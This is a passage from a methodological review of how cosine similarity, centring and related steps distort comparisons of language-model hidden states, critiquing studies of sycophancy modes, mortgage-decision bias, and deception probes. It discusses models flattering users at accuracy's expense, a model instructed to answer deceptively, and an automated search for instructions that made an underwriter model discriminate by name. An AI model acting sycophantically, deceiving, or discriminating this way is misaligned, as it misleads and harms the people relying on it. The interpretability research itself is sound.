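A long remainder can hide a difference even after the researcher removes m. With m = 0, g = 0.5 and e = 5, the similarities are +0.01 and −0.01. This may have happened in the persona experiment by Sun and colleagues, where the cosine classifier remained much worse than the probe after centring. They then kept only ten directions of the hidden space. The cosine classifier's AUC rose by 0.105 to 0.138 when they chose the directions from the probe's weights, but fell by 0.022 to 0.037 when they chose the directions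 along which the states varied most. The information about the persona evidently lay mostly outside the directions of greatest variation.

Probes can miss a difference for the same reason, so a failed probe is not good evidence that the difference is absent. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tests whether probes can read a single-digit intermediate value from a Qwen model's hidden states. A standard probe on single prompts scored between 0.12 and 0.14, while a probe on the differences between minimally different prompts scored between 0.75 and 0.98. Training on 5,249 questions raised the best single-prompt score only to 0.19. Subtracting the hidden state of a minimally different prompt removes most of e along with m, which probably explains the improvement.

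### Four personas with nearly identical hidden states

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They proposed three modes: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, and to avoid conflict. To compare the modes, they used 948 short situations that put someone under social pressure to agree, such as a manager asking for approval of misleading results.

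Jain and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-it each situation four times. Each time, the system prompt, which comes before the user's message, told the model to play a different person: one with each of the three motives, and one who was neutral and honest. The introduction to the role-play, the situation and the closing instruction were the same in all four versions. The researchers recorded the last token's hidden state at six layers, from 14 to 34.

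Two personas in the same situation had a similarity of about 0.99, and so did one persona in two different situations. Since neither change had much effect, the largest part of the hidden state must be something all the prompts share, such as the fixed instructions or the model's general offset. These numbers don't support the researchers' conclusion that the situation accounts for most of the hidden state, because changing the situation would then lower the similarity much more than changing the persona. The values are also rounded too coarsely to show which change had the larger effect. For example, 0.986 and 0.994 both round to 0.99, but their cosine distances, 0.014 and 0.006, differ by a factor of more than two.

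Jain and colleagues also averaged the layer-18 states for each mode over all 948 situations. The cosine distance between the averages was 0.0036 for warmth and conflict avoidance, 0.0070 for warmth and approval, and 0.0102 for approval and conflict avoidance. Averaging cancels most of the remainders, so the distance for each pair is roughly 2g²/(m² + g²). g is therefore about 4% to 7% of the length of m, close to the 5% in the worked example. When they subtracted the neutral persona's state for the same situation before averaging, the similarities between the averages fell to between 0.63 and 0.87.

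Probes trained on the hidden states nevertheless identified the persona with 100% accuracy at all six layers, in situations held out from training. Clustering without labels also recovered the groups perfectly. The paper describes the modes as separable from layer 14 onward, but layer 14 was the first layer analyzed, so the separation could begin earlier.

GPT-4o-mini named the right persona from the response text alone only 57.8% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, since this test included an anti-sycophantic persona and so had five options. Jain and colleagues present this as a mismatch between what the model represents and what it does. However, the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples, using hidden states from a model that had just read the persona description, while GPT-4o-mini had only the response and a scoring guide. A classifier trained on labelled responses would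 have been a fairer comparison.

### How far the persona wording explains the separation

The researchers kept all four versions of each situation on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the probes could not succeed by memorizing situations. But each persona was a single fixed text that appeared on both sides. A probe therefore only needed to detect which of the four persona texts the model had read, and any four distinct texts might have given the same result.

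System prompts leave traces that are easy to detect. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 14 models system prompts from five categories, such as personas, safety rules and formatting instructions. A simple classifier identified the category with 97.8% accuracy on average (chance was 21%) and at least 85% at every layer. It worked even where the overall geometry of the hidden states had barely changed. Perfect accuracy for four fixed personas is therefore close to what one would expect from the wording alone. A stronger test would have used twenty versions of each persona and tested the probes on versions left out of training.

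The wording may also affect what the three modes seem to have in common. Jain and colleagues found that all three shifted the hidden state away from the neutral persona in a shared direction, which made up about 40% of the variation in the shifts. They interpret it as a general direction for sycophancy. But the neutral persona's description is about 30 words long and the others are between 80 and 95, so the shared direction could partly reflect the added length and detail. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem. A single component, which the paper interprets as a signal that the prompt had been modified, accounted for 68% of the variation in the differences between prompt conditions in a Llama-4 model and 96% in Qwen3-235B.

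To rule out the persona wording as the explanation, Jain and colleagues wrote 80 new scenarios with no persona. Twenty were neutral, and each mode had 20 in which the situation itself was meant to bring it out. A vulnerable person sought reassurance in the warmth scenarios, a promotion or another reward was at stake in the approval scenarios, and a hostile person threatened retaliation in the conflict scenarios. New probes trained on these scenarios identified the correct mode in 58 of 60 cases (96.7%) at layer 18 and in all 60 at layer 22.

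This shows that the separation does not require a persona prompt. But it is weak evidence for three internal modes of sycophancy, because each mode had its own kind of scenario. A probe could score just as well by distinguishing threats from promotions. The researchers tested the result against randomly shuffled labels, which rules out luck but not this explanation. They do not report a classifier trained on the scenario texts alone. If one had reached 95%, the hidden states would have added almost nothing. They acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the text.

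The new scenarios had no persona descriptions, so applying the original probes to them was a better test. Accuracy at layer 18 was 35%, close to the one in three expected from guessing. The persona prompts had shifted all the hidden states by a large common amount, so the new states fell on the wrong side of the probes' boundaries. After the researchers standardised each set of states separately, accuracy rose to 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22, but was at most 65% at the other layers.

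The persona prompts and the scenarios had something in common at layer 22. It could be the mode of sycophancy or the subject matter, because the conflict-avoiding persona's description mentions backlash and disapproval, and the matching scenarios contain threats. The average directions for each mode in the two sets of prompts had cosine similarities of only 0.08 to 0.12, which suggests that most of the difference between the personas was specific to the persona prompts.

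### Removing the mode-specific directions

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the model relied on these differences. For each mode, they found the 32 directions that captured most of the shift away from the neutral persona. They removed those directions from the last token's hidden state at one layer and let the model continue. They measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities as a KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. They scaled the result so that 0 is the effect of removing 32 random directions and 1 is the effect of setting the whole state to zero.

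At layer 22, the scores were 0.063 for warmth, 0.008 for approval and 0.012 for conflict avoidance. The largest score at any layer, using either of two methods for finding the directions, was 0.068. The paper summarises this as a change of less than 7% and concludes that the model encodes the modes redundantly.

The 7% is relative to the effect of setting the last token's entire state at that layer to zero, which also erases what the model needs to write a grammatical sentence. It does not mean that fewer than 7% of responses changed. It would be more informative to compare the removal's effect with how much the persona changes the next-token probabilities, which may be very little. At layer 40, near the end of the model, the probabilities read with the logit lens differed between the sycophantic personas and the neutral one by a KL divergence of only 0.05 to 0.11. If setting the state to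 zero produced a divergence of 2, a removal with as large an effect as the persona itself would score about 5%.

Later layers could also have recovered the persona from the tokens that describe it, because the researchers changed only the last token's state. This probably matters more here than any information left in the edited state. In a related test, they removed the ten strongest directions and trained a probe on what remained. At layer 18, the probe correctly identified 41%, 29% and 31% of the states for the three modes. The average is about 34%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

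In other experiments, leftover information is the main problem. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, removed the direction a probe had learned and then trained a new probe on the edited states. The new probe was as accurate as the original in almost every case, so a small change in the output could not show that the model didn't use the information. Jiang then kept removing directions until probes failed or 256 directions were gone. On a task that required tracking whether a count was odd or even, this reduced two pretrained models' accuracy above chance by 71% and 89%, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. The models had only 130 and 160 million parameters and were fine-tuned for an artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chat models. Still, retraining the probe takes little compute and is a useful check on any experiment of this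 kind.

Jain and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They took the average shift for each mode, restricted it to its eight main directions, and added it to the neutral persona's states at layer 18. This reproduced 98% of the full persona's effect for approval, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. The standard deviations were 34, 230 and 232 percentage points, so only the result for approval is reasonably firm. For approval at least, a shift that is barely visible in the raw similarities can change the model's behavior.

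### Mortgage applications that differ only in a name

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, created 1,500 pairs of fictional mortgage applications. The two applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model with 48 layers, had to answer A to approve each application or B to deny it.

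The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. It decided differently in only 22 of the 1,500 pairs, favouring the White-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). The model's confidence did not differ measurably between the two groups either.

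At the last token, the cosine similarity between the two hidden states in a pair was close to 1 at every layer, dipping slightly in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann attribute this to the text the prompts share. They also averaged the difference between the two states over all pairs. The length of this average difference grew from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. At layers 24 and 46, it was about 1% of the length of a hidden state.

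Two vectors of equal length that differ by 1% of that length have a cosine similarity of 0.99995, so a plot of cosine similarity could hardly have shown the difference. Individual pairs probably differ by more than 1%, because averaging cancels whatever is peculiar to each name. The 1% difference is still far smaller than in the sycophancy study, where the modes' average states were 8% to 14% of a state's length apart. This is not surprising, since the prompts here differed by only a name, while those in the sycophancy study differed by a paragraph.

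The difference between groups grew from layer 24 to a peak at layer 46, but it was about 1% of the hidden states' size at both layers. Most of its growth therefore reflects the growth of the residual stream as a whole, although Tripathy and Buckmann describe it as amplification of a demographic signal. They also interpret the drop in the last layer as a final safeguard against bias, but the drop may instead have occurred because the software recorded the last state after the model's final normalisation step, which shrinks the whole state. Jiang warns that the usual recording option does this in another family of models.

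There is better evidence that the difference has something to do with race. When Tripathy and Buckmann paired applications whose names were both White-associated or both Black-associated, the average difference was much shorter, both in absolute terms and relative to the hidden states. But a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into more interpretable features, revealed no features related to race.

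### Pushing the decisions with the difference vector

To see whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the hidden states. Adding it once moves the hidden state of an application with a White-associated name to about where that of the matching application with a Black-associated name would be on average. They tried multiples up to 40 on the 32 approved applications with White-associated names in a sample of 100 pairs. The largest multiple turned nearly all the approvals into denials at layers 18 to 24 but had little effect at early and late layers.

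Adding 40 times the natural difference means adding a vector about 40% of the size of the hidden state. The experiment shows that the model's decision is sensitive to this direction, but not that an ordinary difference in names affects the decision. The nearly identical approval rates suggest that it usually doesn't. In the control, differences between names associated with the same race were much less effective at changing decisions. But this may partly reflect their size, because those vectors were shorter to begin with and the method multiplies whatever length they have. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would have separated the effect of direction from the effect of size.

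The same problem affects a test in which the researchers took difference vectors from late layers and added them at layer 24. Adding only 10 times the layer 46 vector reversed all 32 approvals, and they concluded that the late difference carries information relevant to the decision. But the layer 46 vector is much longer than layer 24's own difference vector, so adding 10 times it makes a far larger change than adding 10 times layer 24's vector.

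Steering in the opposite direction rarely turned denials of applicants with Black-associated names into approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann see this as evidence of an asymmetric bias. However, the comparison changes both the steering direction and the original decision, and the model denied almost three quarters of applications anyway. A large disturbance in any direction might produce denials more easily than approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the asymmetry was reversed, and decisions on Black-associated names were the easiest to change. Steering made the output of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct incoherent, so its changed decisions were not meaningful.

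A separate experiment avoided these problems by leaving the hidden states alone. The researchers had another language model search for instructions to the underwriter that would lower approvals for Black-associated names while keeping approvals for White-associated names stable. The best instructions from one run told the underwriter to favour applicants whose presentation, including their name and region, suggested "social credibility". With these instructions, the underwriter approved 37.6% of applications with White-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names on 500 new pairs. The other three runs gave gaps of 21.6, 7.8 and 1.8 percentage points.

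The two applications in each pair still differed only in the name, so their hidden states would probably have been very similar here too. Yet changing the name, which made no measurable difference under neutral instructions, led to very different approval rates under other instructions. This is the clearest evidence in the study that high similarity does not show equal treatment.

### Information that a probe can read and a model does not use

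A difference that a probe can read from hidden states also does not necessarily affect the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that reads from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's hidden states whether a factual statement is true. They gave the model statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its hidden states into features. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to small changes in it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

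Removing 23 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 10.5% of statements, averaged over five repetitions. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed the answer for 5.9%, and removing random features changed it for 1.0%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the figures for removing 28 features were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%, in the same order.

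The features favoured only by the probe were therefore relevant to the model, and on new statements the difference between them and the shared features was modest. But the features that changed the probe's output most were not the ones that changed the model's answers most. Tiwari and colleagues found that removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's output by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared ones. A probe that separates two groups perfectly shows that the hidden states contain information about the group, but not that the model uses it. Testing whether it does requires changing the hidden states and observing the effect on the model's output.

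## Removing the shared part before measuring

When the shared component m is much longer than the rest of a hidden state, the obvious remedy is to subtract it before measuring angles. Different estimates of m remove different things. The mean hidden state over general text contains only the offset that the model adds to nearly any input. The mean over the compared prompts also contains the template's contribution. The hidden state of a matched baseline prompt contains both, along with much of what is specific to its scenario. Researchers can also delete the few directions in which the states vary most, or rescale every direction to the same variance.

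The worked example with m = 10, g = 0.5 and e = 1 shows the effect of each subtraction. Suppose m consists of a general offset of length 8 and a perpendicular template contribution of length 6 (8² + 6² = 10²). Suppose also that each prompt has a neutral counterpart midway between the two groups, and that the prompt's remainder and its counterpart's remainder have a similarity of 0.8.

| Subtracted from each state | Within-group similarity | Between-group similarity | Raw gap |
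|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.005 |
| Mean over general text | 0.973 | 0.960 | 0.013 |
| Mean over all prompts on the template | 0.200 | −0.200 | 0.400 |
| Matched neutral prompt | 0.385 | −0.385 | 0.769 |

The distance between the two group means is the same in every row.

### The mean over general text

A researcher can estimate the model's general offset by averaging its hidden states at each layer over a large sample of ordinary text. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues did this in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) to find better steering vectors, which are added to hidden states to change a model's output. They averaged GPT-2 XL's states over stories from one genre at a time and looked up the words that best matched each average. The averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all matched the same five words: "unthinkable",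 "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the mean over general training text, the fantasy average matched "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports average matched "victorious" and "triumph".

Subtracting the general mean also made the vectors more useful. In GPT-J-6B, Jorgensen and colleagues averaged the hidden states over examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the result at layer 15. Accuracy on six such tasks was 29.2% without the subtraction and 45.7% with it. Most of the improvement came from two tasks, and there was none at some layers.

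This method suits groups of prompts that have no template in common. It also suits comparisons across several prompt sets, because the reference stays the same when the prompts change. When the prompts share a template, it leaves in too much of the shared part, as in Tuomi's "My grandmother said" example, where the sentence frame still dominated the result at layer 20.

The reference text should also resemble the prompts in form. If the comparison uses the last token of a chat template, an average over ordinary prose will not include what that token and the chat format contribute. An average over varied chat messages, taken at the same token, is a better reference.

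### The mean over all prompts on the template

When two groups of prompts share a template, researchers usually average all the hidden states at a given layer and token position, then subtract that average from each one. This is what most researchers mean by centring.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, measured the effect of centring in Pythia-160m, a small language model. They sorted hidden states from layer 6 into clusters. The average similarity between the clusters' centres was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 afterwards. They liken the raw states to stars in a distant galaxy, which are far apart but lie in almost the same direction from Earth.

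The 0.362 shows how much the shared mean can add to a similarity. Brzozowski and Chung take the 0.002 as a sign that the centres are spread evenly around the origin, but it is weak evidence, because centring a large set of vectors of similar length forces their average similarity close to 0 however they are arranged.

*Bongard* shows more clearly what centring can reveal, because it compares related pairs of states with unrelated ones. In one family of tasks, the related states came from a multiple-choice question and a yes-or-no question about the same evidence. Before centring, their cosine distance was 0.0051 (a similarity of 0.995), against 0.0071 for unrelated states. After centring, the similarity was 0.46 for related pairs and −0.01 for unrelated ones. In a different family of tasks, related pairs had the same raw similarity of 0.995 but a centred similarity of 0.00. The raw similarity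 therefore didn't distinguish the two families, although only the first had a measurable correspondence between paired states.

Centring also showed that the state for the multiple-choice question did not indicate the right answer. It was closer to the state for rejecting a wrong option (0.54) than to the state for accepting the right one (0.46), even though the model answered 99.6% of these questions correctly. The researchers concluded that the answer depends on the hidden states at the individual options.

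The problem of a large mean also arises outside hidden states. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways to score how well a description such as "pets" fits a neuron. Each score compares two lists of numbers over the same inputs, one recording the neuron's activations and the other whether the description applies. Cosine similarity passed their basic checks and came second on neurons whose function was known, just behind Pearson correlation. But they hesitate to rely on it because it is very sensitive to the neuron's average activation.

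Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 for three pictures of pets and 0 for pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "pet" has a cosine similarity of 1 with the activations, and "mammal", which also covers the bear and the monkey, has 0.77. Adding 10 to every activation leaves the difference between pets and other animals unchanged, but "pet" falls to 0.74 and "mammal" rises to 0.92, so the worse description now scores higher. The Pearson correlations stay at 1 and 0.45, because Pearson correlation subtracts the mean of each list first.

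Computing the Pearson correlation between two hidden states can't replace centring. Pearson correlation subtracts the average of a state's coordinates from every coordinate of that state, whereas centring subtracts from each coordinate its own average over the prompts. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation ranked the sentence pairs almost identically in every model, including those with severe anisotropy.

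Centring also removes the false gap that appears in group comparisons when one group is more varied than the other. In the earlier example with no group offset, the average similarities within and between the groups all fall to about 0 after centring.

If the groups differ in size, the overall mean lies closer to the larger group, and subtracting it distorts the within-group similarities. In the worked example, with 150 prompts in group A and 50 in group B, the similarities are 0.06 for A and 0.36 for B, when both should be 0.20. Subtracting the average of the two group means instead avoids this.

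The other mistake is to centre each group on its own mean, which removes the gap between groups that the researcher wants to measure. Separate centring does make sense for some questions. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) uses it to compare keys and queries, the vectors that determine which tokens attend to which. The aim was to find which keys match which queries, and a general difference between the two kinds of vector would have obscured the matches.

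### Similarities that centring fixes in advance

Vectors centred on their own mean always add up to zero, and this constrains the angles between them. Take K group means and subtract their average from each. The centred means sum to zero, so the squared length of the sum is also zero. Expanding it gives

(sum of the K squared lengths) + (sum of the K(K − 1) dot products between different means) = 0

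If every centred mean has length r, the squared lengths add up to Kr², and the dot products must average −r²/(K − 1). Dividing by r² gives the average cosine similarity:

average similarity = −1/(K − 1)

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves this identity and applies it to research on neural collapse, in which the class means of a trained classifier spread out as evenly as possible. In a perfectly even arrangement, every pair of centred means has a similarity of −1/(K − 1). But any set of centred means with equal lengths has that average similarity, so an average close to that value is not evidence of collapse. The researchers therefore withdrew evidence of this kind from one of their earlier reports.

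With two groups, the centred means are equal and opposite, so their similarity is always −1. A similarity of −1 between the centred means of harmful and harmless prompts is therefore not evidence about the model. With three centred means of equal length, every pair has a similarity of −0.5, because three equally long vectors can only sum to zero if they are 120 degrees apart. With four or more of equal length, the average similarity is still fixed, but the similarities of individual pairs can vary. Four such means average −1/3 whether they are evenly spread or form two identical pairs on opposite sides of the centre. The individual similarities, or the distances between the means, distinguish these cases.

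The same constraint applies to individual prompts. The average similarity over all pairs has to be about 0, so if the similarity within groups is +0.2, the similarity between equally large groups must be about −0.2. The negative sign does not mean that the model represents the groups as opposites.

*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) reports similarities for three models that generate both text and images. In one of them, UniAR, the average similarity between random tokens was 0.75 for two text tokens, 0.74 for two image tokens and 0.65 for one of each. Centring the states on the midpoint between text and images changed these values to 0.17, 0.16 and −0.17. The last value is almost exactly the first with its sign reversed, as the formula for two groups predicts, so it adds no information. The other two models show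 the same pattern.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether happy images and happy sentences have similar hidden states by comparing distances between average hidden states, which do not depend on the origin. In UniAR, the average for happy images was 53 times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences.

They also rescaled every state to length 1 before centring. In one model, the text states were about 19 times as long as the image states, so without rescaling they would have almost entirely determined the midpoint. Prompts that share a template usually have states of similar length, so rescaling changes little. However, if the mean includes a token with a massive activation, that token's state will largely determine it.

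### Subtracting a matched baseline from each prompt

Centring doesn't remove the prompt-specific remainder e, which can still hide the group offset if it is large. Paired subtraction removes part of e as well. For each prompt, the researcher writes a baseline version with the same scenario but without the property of interest, such as a request for medical advice that doesn't say who is asking. Subtracting the baseline's hidden state from the prompt's leaves a deviation vector.

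Subtracting the baseline also adds noise, because the baseline has its own remainder. If both remainders have length e and their cosine similarity is r, their difference has a squared length of 2(1 − r)e². This is smaller than the original e² only if r is above 0.5. With r = 0.8, as in the table, it falls to 0.4e². With r = 0.2, it rises to 1.6e², and subtracting the template mean would have been better.

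It is easy to check which case applies by estimating r. The estimate is the average cosine similarity between each prompt in a group and its own baseline, after centring the prompts on their mean and the baselines on theirs. It tends to be high when the prompt and its baseline differ by only a word or two, and low when they are only loosely related.

The same idea works for text that follows the prompt. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) studies how long a model's hidden states retain traces of a prompt. It runs the model on two different prompts followed by the same continuation, subtracts one run's hidden states from the other's, and averages the difference over a window of consecutive tokens. Because the continuation is the same in both runs, the difference can only come from the prompts. Repeating this with many continuations separates the part of the difference that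 is always present from the part that depends on the continuation.

Deviation vectors can make unrelated states look similar, an artefact in the opposite direction from that of centring. Suppose the states a, b and c are perpendicular to one another and all have length L, and c is the baseline. The dot product of a − c and b − c is L², because the only nonzero term is c · c. Each difference has a squared length of 2L², so their cosine similarity is 0.5. This similarity comes entirely from the −c in both deviation vectors, since a and b are perpendicular.

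If the baseline's distinctive part has length n and those of a and b each have length g, the similarity after subtraction is n²/(n² + g²). This is 0.5 when n = g and 0.8 when n = 2g. Jain and colleagues subtracted a neutral persona, so the similarities of 0.63 to 0.87 they found between sycophancy modes should be compared with 0.5 or more, not with 0.

The artefact can appear even if the property has no effect. If the "doctor", "patient" and neutral versions of a scenario have remainders that are equally long and equally similar to one another, with no group offset, the doctor and patient deviations from the neutral prompt will still have a similarity of 0.5 because they share that prompt's noise. Comparing deviations from different scenarios avoids this, as does writing a separate neutral version for each group. Neither method removes the effect of features common to all the neutral prompts,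 such as being shorter than the others.

When there are only two groups, it is simpler to leave out the neutral baseline, subtract the hidden state for each patient prompt from that for the matching doctor prompt, and compare the differences across scenarios. If changing "patient" to "doctor" shifts the hidden state in a consistent direction, the differences will have a positive average similarity, which is 0.71 in the worked example with r = 0.8. If it doesn't, the average will be about 0, a natural zero that deviations from a common baseline lack. A positive average does not show what the direction represents, since the difference in wording alone can also produce a consistent direction.

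Subtracting any constant vector from all the states leaves such differences unchanged. Zeng and colleagues could therefore compare their steering vectors, each an average difference over 100 matched pairs, regardless of where the origin was. In UniAR, the happy–sad vector from text had a similarity of 0.47 with the one from images.

### Coordinates that dominate even after centring

A coordinate with a large, nearly constant value raises every cosine similarity, and centring fixes this. Centring does not help when a coordinate varies a lot from one state to the next, because the variation remains and determines which pairs look similar.

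Suppose one extra coordinate in the worked example is +5 in half of the centred states and −5 in the rest, regardless of group. Two states now have a similarity of about +0.95 if their signs on that coordinate match and about −0.95 if they don't. The average gap between the groups shrinks from 0.4 to 0.02.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by deleting the coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity and checking how well similarities computed from the rest predicted the original ones. In XLNet's last layer, after they deleted one of 768 coordinates, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% with one coordinate deleted and 23% with three deleted. In the early layers, deleting coordinates made little difference.

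These coordinates affected the models' behaviour less than they affected cosine similarity. When Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant coordinates to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predicted words barely changed. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Many of the extreme values occurred at full stops or at the first token of the input, so a raw similarity in those layers may largely reflect punctuation and position.

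A researcher can check for dominant coordinates using the terms of the cosine formula. Coordinate i contributes

u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

to the similarity of u and v, and the contributions add up to the whole. After centring, it is also worth computing each coordinate's share of the total variance. With 4,096 equally variable coordinates, each would have 0.02%. Parupudi classed a model as crowded if a single coordinate had more than 1%, and found 41% in GPT-2.

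### Removing the largest directions

One way to deal with excessive variation is to subtract the states' mean from each state, then remove the directions along which the states vary most (the top principal components). This method is called "all-but-the-top". Unlike deleting individual coordinates, it also works when those directions combine many coordinates.

Parupudi tested this removal on pairs of sentences that people had labelled for similarity, paraphrase or entailment. The score was the rank correlation between the labels and the cosine similarities. In the nine models whose vectors were crowded together, deleting one direction raised the average score from 0.324 to 0.364, and deleting ten raised it to 0.417. In the ten models whose vectors were well spread, deleting ten directions lowered the score by 0.014, presumably because those directions carried useful information.

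Before any deletion, the best alternative to cosine similarity outperformed it by 0.055 in the crowded models. Parupudi found that deleting the ten largest directions reduced this advantage by 87%, while deleting ten random directions as a control reduced it by only 10%. The benefit therefore came from removing the largest directions rather than from having fewer directions.

These results come from sentences on many different subjects. The method is riskier for comparing two groups on one template, because the largest direction may be the group difference itself. In the worked example, the offset of ±0.5 gives a variance of 0.25 along g. The remainders have a total variance of 1, so even if they were spread evenly over only 50 directions, each direction would have a variance of 0.02. Deleting the largest direction would then remove the group difference, and the researcher would wrongly conclude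 that there was none.

To prevent this, the researcher can centre each group on its own mean, find the directions of greatest variance in the combined data, and delete those directions from the jointly centred states. The offset between groups then doesn't affect which directions are deleted, though some of it may still be lost if it overlaps with one of them.

The number of directions deleted also matters. Timkey and van Schijndel found that deleting one direction worked better than deleting seven in RoBERTa, while no number produced a significant improvement in GPT-2's last layer. Since there is no general rule, it is best to choose the number before looking at the gap, or to report results for several numbers.

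### Standardising and whitening

Standardising centres the states, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Whitening does the same with the principal components, so the states have equal variance in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated.

Standardising worked best in Timkey and van Schijndel's experiments, which compared four models' word similarities with human ratings from four datasets. Subtracting the mean improved the agreement in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three highly variable coordinates still dominated. Standardising improved it in nearly all layers of every model. After standardising, the last layers agreed with the human ratings about as well as the middle ones. Earlier researchers had concluded that the last layers represent word meaning poorly, evidently because the dominant coordinates hid the information.

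Brzozowski and Chung argue against dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. They consider the residual stream's axes arbitrary, so they see no justification for rescaling along them and think centring is enough. Centring removes the shared offset, as they say, but it leaves the highly variable coordinates that caused the failures in GPT-2 and XLNet. The axes are probably not entirely arbitrary either, because Adam adjusts each parameter separately and seems to contribute to the extreme coordinates.

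A proof by Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, shows how much the choice of scale can affect cosine similarity. They studied recommendation models that predict whether a user will choose an item from the dot product of the user's vector and the item's vector. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (1, 1). The scores are 2 and 0, and the cosine similarity between the items is 0. If we triple the first coordinate of every item and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3, all the scores stay the same, but the similarity between the items becomes 0.8. If we rescale the second coordinate this way instead, it becomes −0.8.

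Whether training determines the scale depends on how it penalises large values. One common penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, which doesn't change under this rescaling. All scales are then equally good solutions, and Steck and colleagues show that one of them gives any two different items a similarity of 0. If the penalty applies to the two matrices separately, the similarities are unique, though not necessarily meaningful.

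Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep networks but prove the result only for linear models. Their exact argument does not carry over to the residual stream, because language models divide a hidden state by its overall size before each attention or MLP step, and rescaling one coordinate would change that size. But a coordinate's size need not match its importance, as with the dominant coordinates in GPT-2 and XLNet, because later layers can give a large coordinate a small weight. No scale is neutral, so if a gap appears only with standardising or only without it, the researcher should report both results.

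Whitening is rarely suitable for prompts that share a template, because it requires far more prompts than the hidden state has dimensions. With 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the centred states span at most 199 directions. Whitening makes the variance equal in all of these directions, which forces all 200 states to be equally far apart. Every pair then has a cosine similarity of −1/199, regardless of which groups the prompts belong to.

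Even with many prompts, whitening can hide the difference between groups if it is computed from the prompts being compared. It gives all d directions equal variance, including the one that separates the groups, so the gap between average within-group and between-group similarity can be at most about 2/d, or 0.0005 for 4,096 dimensions. Standardising has a milder version of this problem when the groups differ mainly in a few coordinates, because it gives thousands of irrelevant coordinates equal weight. It is better to estimate the variances from a large sample of other text, or from the variation within each group.

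Published descriptions of these steps are not always accurate. Brzozowski and Chung examined a method in which, according to its original paper, the activations had been standardised, but they found no centring or standardising in the public code.

### When centring made the results worse

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested whether demographic groups whose opinions differ more are also further apart in a language model's hidden states. The study covers 169 groups, each defined by one of six pairs of attributes, such as race and religion (Asian and Hindu), age and party (aged 18–29 and Democrat), or education and income. For every pair of groups, Robbani calculated how much their answers to Pew Research Center surveys differed. He then gave Mistral-7B a short description of each group, recorded the last token's hidden state, and calculated the cosine distance between these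 states for the same pairs. He used a rank correlation to measure how well the two sets of distances agreed.

The hidden states were strongly anisotropic. The length of their mean was 95% of their average length. At layer 17, centring them by subtracting this mean raised the correlation over all types together from 0.185 to 0.301. However, it lowered the correlation within each of the three types that Robbani checked.

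| Pairs compared | Raw states | Centred states |
|---|---|---|
| All types together | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

Robbani attributes the overall gain to differences in scale between the types. The descriptions name the attributes as well as their values, so groups of the same type share more wording and have more similar hidden states. Only about one in six pairs among the 169 groups are of the same type. Centring can therefore improve the overall correlation by putting the types on a more comparable scale, even if it doesn't represent the groups within any type more accurately. Robbani did not adopt centring and based his conclusions on the correlations within types.

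This explains the rise but not why the other correlations fell. One likely reason is that centring can disturb the order of the distances, because cosine similarity ignores how far a state is from the new origin. A rank correlation depends only on that order, so it isn't affected by the raw similarities being crowded together near 1.

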